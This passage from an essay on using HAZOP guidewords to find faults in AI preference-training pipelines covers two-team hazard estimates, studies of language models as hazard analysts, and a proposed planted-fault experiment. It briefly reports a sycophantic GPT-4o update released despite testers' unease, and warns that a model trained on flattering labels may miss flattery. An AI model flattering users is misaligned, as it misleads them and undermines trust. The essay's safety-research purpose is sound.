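| Subject | First list | Second list | Shared | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military equipment, midway | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Military equipment, at the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| Hospital antibiotics | 50 | 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| Warfarin service | 61 | 72 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 |

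The military figures come from two companies competing for the same British defence contract. They are the closest to a guideword study because both companies used HAZOP, along with checklists and past experience. By the end, the companies together seemed to have found 46 of about 47 hazards. Some of the improvement was probably real, since both had continued working and the customer had dropped some optional features. But a different auditor matched the second pair of lists and may have been more willing to call two hazards the same. The companies also agreed less about severity, giving the same rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they both found.

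The estimate is too low when teams share blind spots. Suppose a pipeline has 100 faults, half of them obvious and half obscure. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious fault and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 45 faults, 32.5 of which the other team also finds, and together they find 57.5. The formula gives a total of about 62, so the teams appear to have found 92% of the faults when they have found only 57.5%. Faults that neither team could find don't affect the formula. This is a serious limitation for preference data, because engineers who have read the same papers and worked at the same few companies are likely to overlook the same things.

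The estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two teams find few of the same faults, many others probably remain unfound, unless the teams were examining different things or someone compared their lists too strictly and counted the same fault twice. Even if the teams find nearly all the same faults, the developer still doesn't know what both missed.

A developer can reduce shared blind spots by choosing teams with different backgrounds or methods, and by giving each team the incident records once it has run out of its own ideas. Other fields have been slow to combine methods. In the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of 62 studies used only one method.

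### Language models as analysts

A language model could be an inexpensive extra analyst. Engineers have been trying to automate guideword studies since the 1970s, and Taylor's *Automated HAZOP revisited* draws on more than 30 years of applying such techniques to examine why they haven't replaced costly manual studies. Language models need much less preparation than earlier software, and they may have been trained on research that the human team hasn't read. This could help with the 11 faults that the guidewords prompted only for an analyst with the relevant knowledge.

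In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' version, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. This suggests that a worksheet can closely resemble an expert's even when much of its reasoning is wrong. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, with little variety in how they proposed to reduce risk.

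Those models included GPT-4o and are well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, found a large difference between stronger and weaker models. They had language models run an STPA on the software that used them to analyse hazards, and checked the results against 29 safety principles. A pair that included Claude Opus 4.8 covered 26, while a weaker pair covered 15. The models' instructions encoded the principles, and a program checked for matching wording, so this is better evidence that stronger models apply safety principles than that they discover new hazards.

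The software in that study creates an empty slot for every combination of control action and heading, and the model must fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply. The same arrangement would suit guidewords, because a model couldn't skip LATE, though its answer could still be poor. Models from five companies identified between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so the choice of model can matter a lot. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an apparent jump to full coverage in an earlier experiment disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

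Language models can now produce hazard analyses quickly. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, produced about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, but had few expert worksheets from industry to check them against. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to list the hazards of a simple app that recommends hiking trails. It listed 1,159 for less than $2, and they merged these into 50 with the model's help. The list included one they said they wouldn't otherwise have anticipated, that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. People still had to decide which hazards were relevant and important.

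A preference team could do the same, but only after finishing its own discussion, as with a checklist. It should use models from more than one developer, because a model trained on labels that favour flattery may fail to flag a flattering answer, the fault the team most needs to notice.

### Findings that change nothing

The main objection to the fifth premise is that even a complete list of hazards prevents nothing if the developer ignores it. According to Leveson, company audits had identified serious risks at BP's Texas City refinery before the explosion there, but nobody acted on them, and the site's culture discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their managers. In a milder case, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

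A study can even make matters worse. Baybutt warns that the apparent structure of a HAZOP gives a deceptive sense of security. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) describes a "check the box" mentality that persists in hazard reviews even though investigations of disasters have revealed hazards that reviewers missed. A manager who sees 150 completed rows may feel safer than one who sees none, whatever the rows contain. Long studies are also a problem because someone has to decide which of several hundred recommendations are urgent.

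Leveson observes that changes become so expensive late in development that engineers come under pressure not to find major problems. A preference team that meets before the developer signs the annotation contract can fix a problem in the instructions just by rewriting them. If the team finds the same problem after training, the developer may have to pay for new labels and another training run.

The best reply is that a developer can make the fifth premise true by deciding some things in advance. IEC recommends that someone with enough authority take responsibility for the recommendations before the study starts. The developer can also state beforehand which test results would delay a release. Some findings will still have no complete remedy. Guidewords reach ten of the challenges on Casper and colleagues' list, and the survey classes four of those as fundamental, meaning that better RLHF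 can reduce them but not fully solve them. For those four, the useful response is to add a safeguard outside the preference pipeline or to decide not to rely on human preferences for that task.

Discussion may also be useful even when it leads to no formal recommendation. Four of the five people in the six-hour warfarin workshop said it had changed how they understood the risks in their work, compared with one of the five in the two-hour session.

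### A fair test

Nobody has yet measured whether guidewords help a preference team find more faults. An experiment could test this on a small working pipeline, with its code, annotation guide and sample labels. Researchers who won't take part in the analysis would plant 20 faults in it. Some should be mechanical, such as an interface that inverts labels only on phones, and others should involve judgement, such as instructions that reward a confident tone. A few should appear only when two nodes interact. Some should also be absent from the published literature, because otherwise the test would partly measure which participants had read it.

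The experimenters would assign people to teams at random. Half the teams would use guidewords, with nodes and parameters fixed before anyone planted the faults. The other half would brainstorm freely, with the same documents, the same hours and equally good leaders. CV-HAZOP had no such control group. Further groups could use STPA or a language model.

Judges who don't know which group produced a finding would match it to the planted faults. A finding that matches none of them may still be real, because the pipeline may contain faults that nobody planted. The judges could check doubtful cases by correcting the suspected fault, retraining the reward model and seeing whether its scores change. The results should include false alarms and hours of work as well as faults found, since a team that lists every fault it can imagine will find most of the planted ones but waste the developer's time.

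Suppose teams find an average of 8 of the 20 faults by free brainstorming and 11 with guidewords, and teams within each group typically differ from their average by about 3. The experiment would then need about 16 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each team spent the 150 working hours estimated for the full study, the total would be 4,800 hours. If teams of four instead spent four hours on only the judgement and filtering nodes, the total would be 512 hours, but the experimenters would have to plant all the faults in those two nodes.

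Planted faults are unavoidably limited to those somebody thought of. The experimenters could partly make up for this by adding real pipelines in which a fault was discovered later, provided that they chose the cases without regard to which method had missed the fault and that the teams had never heard of the cases. Because the experimenters would know how many faults they had planted, they could also check how far the two-team estimate falls short.
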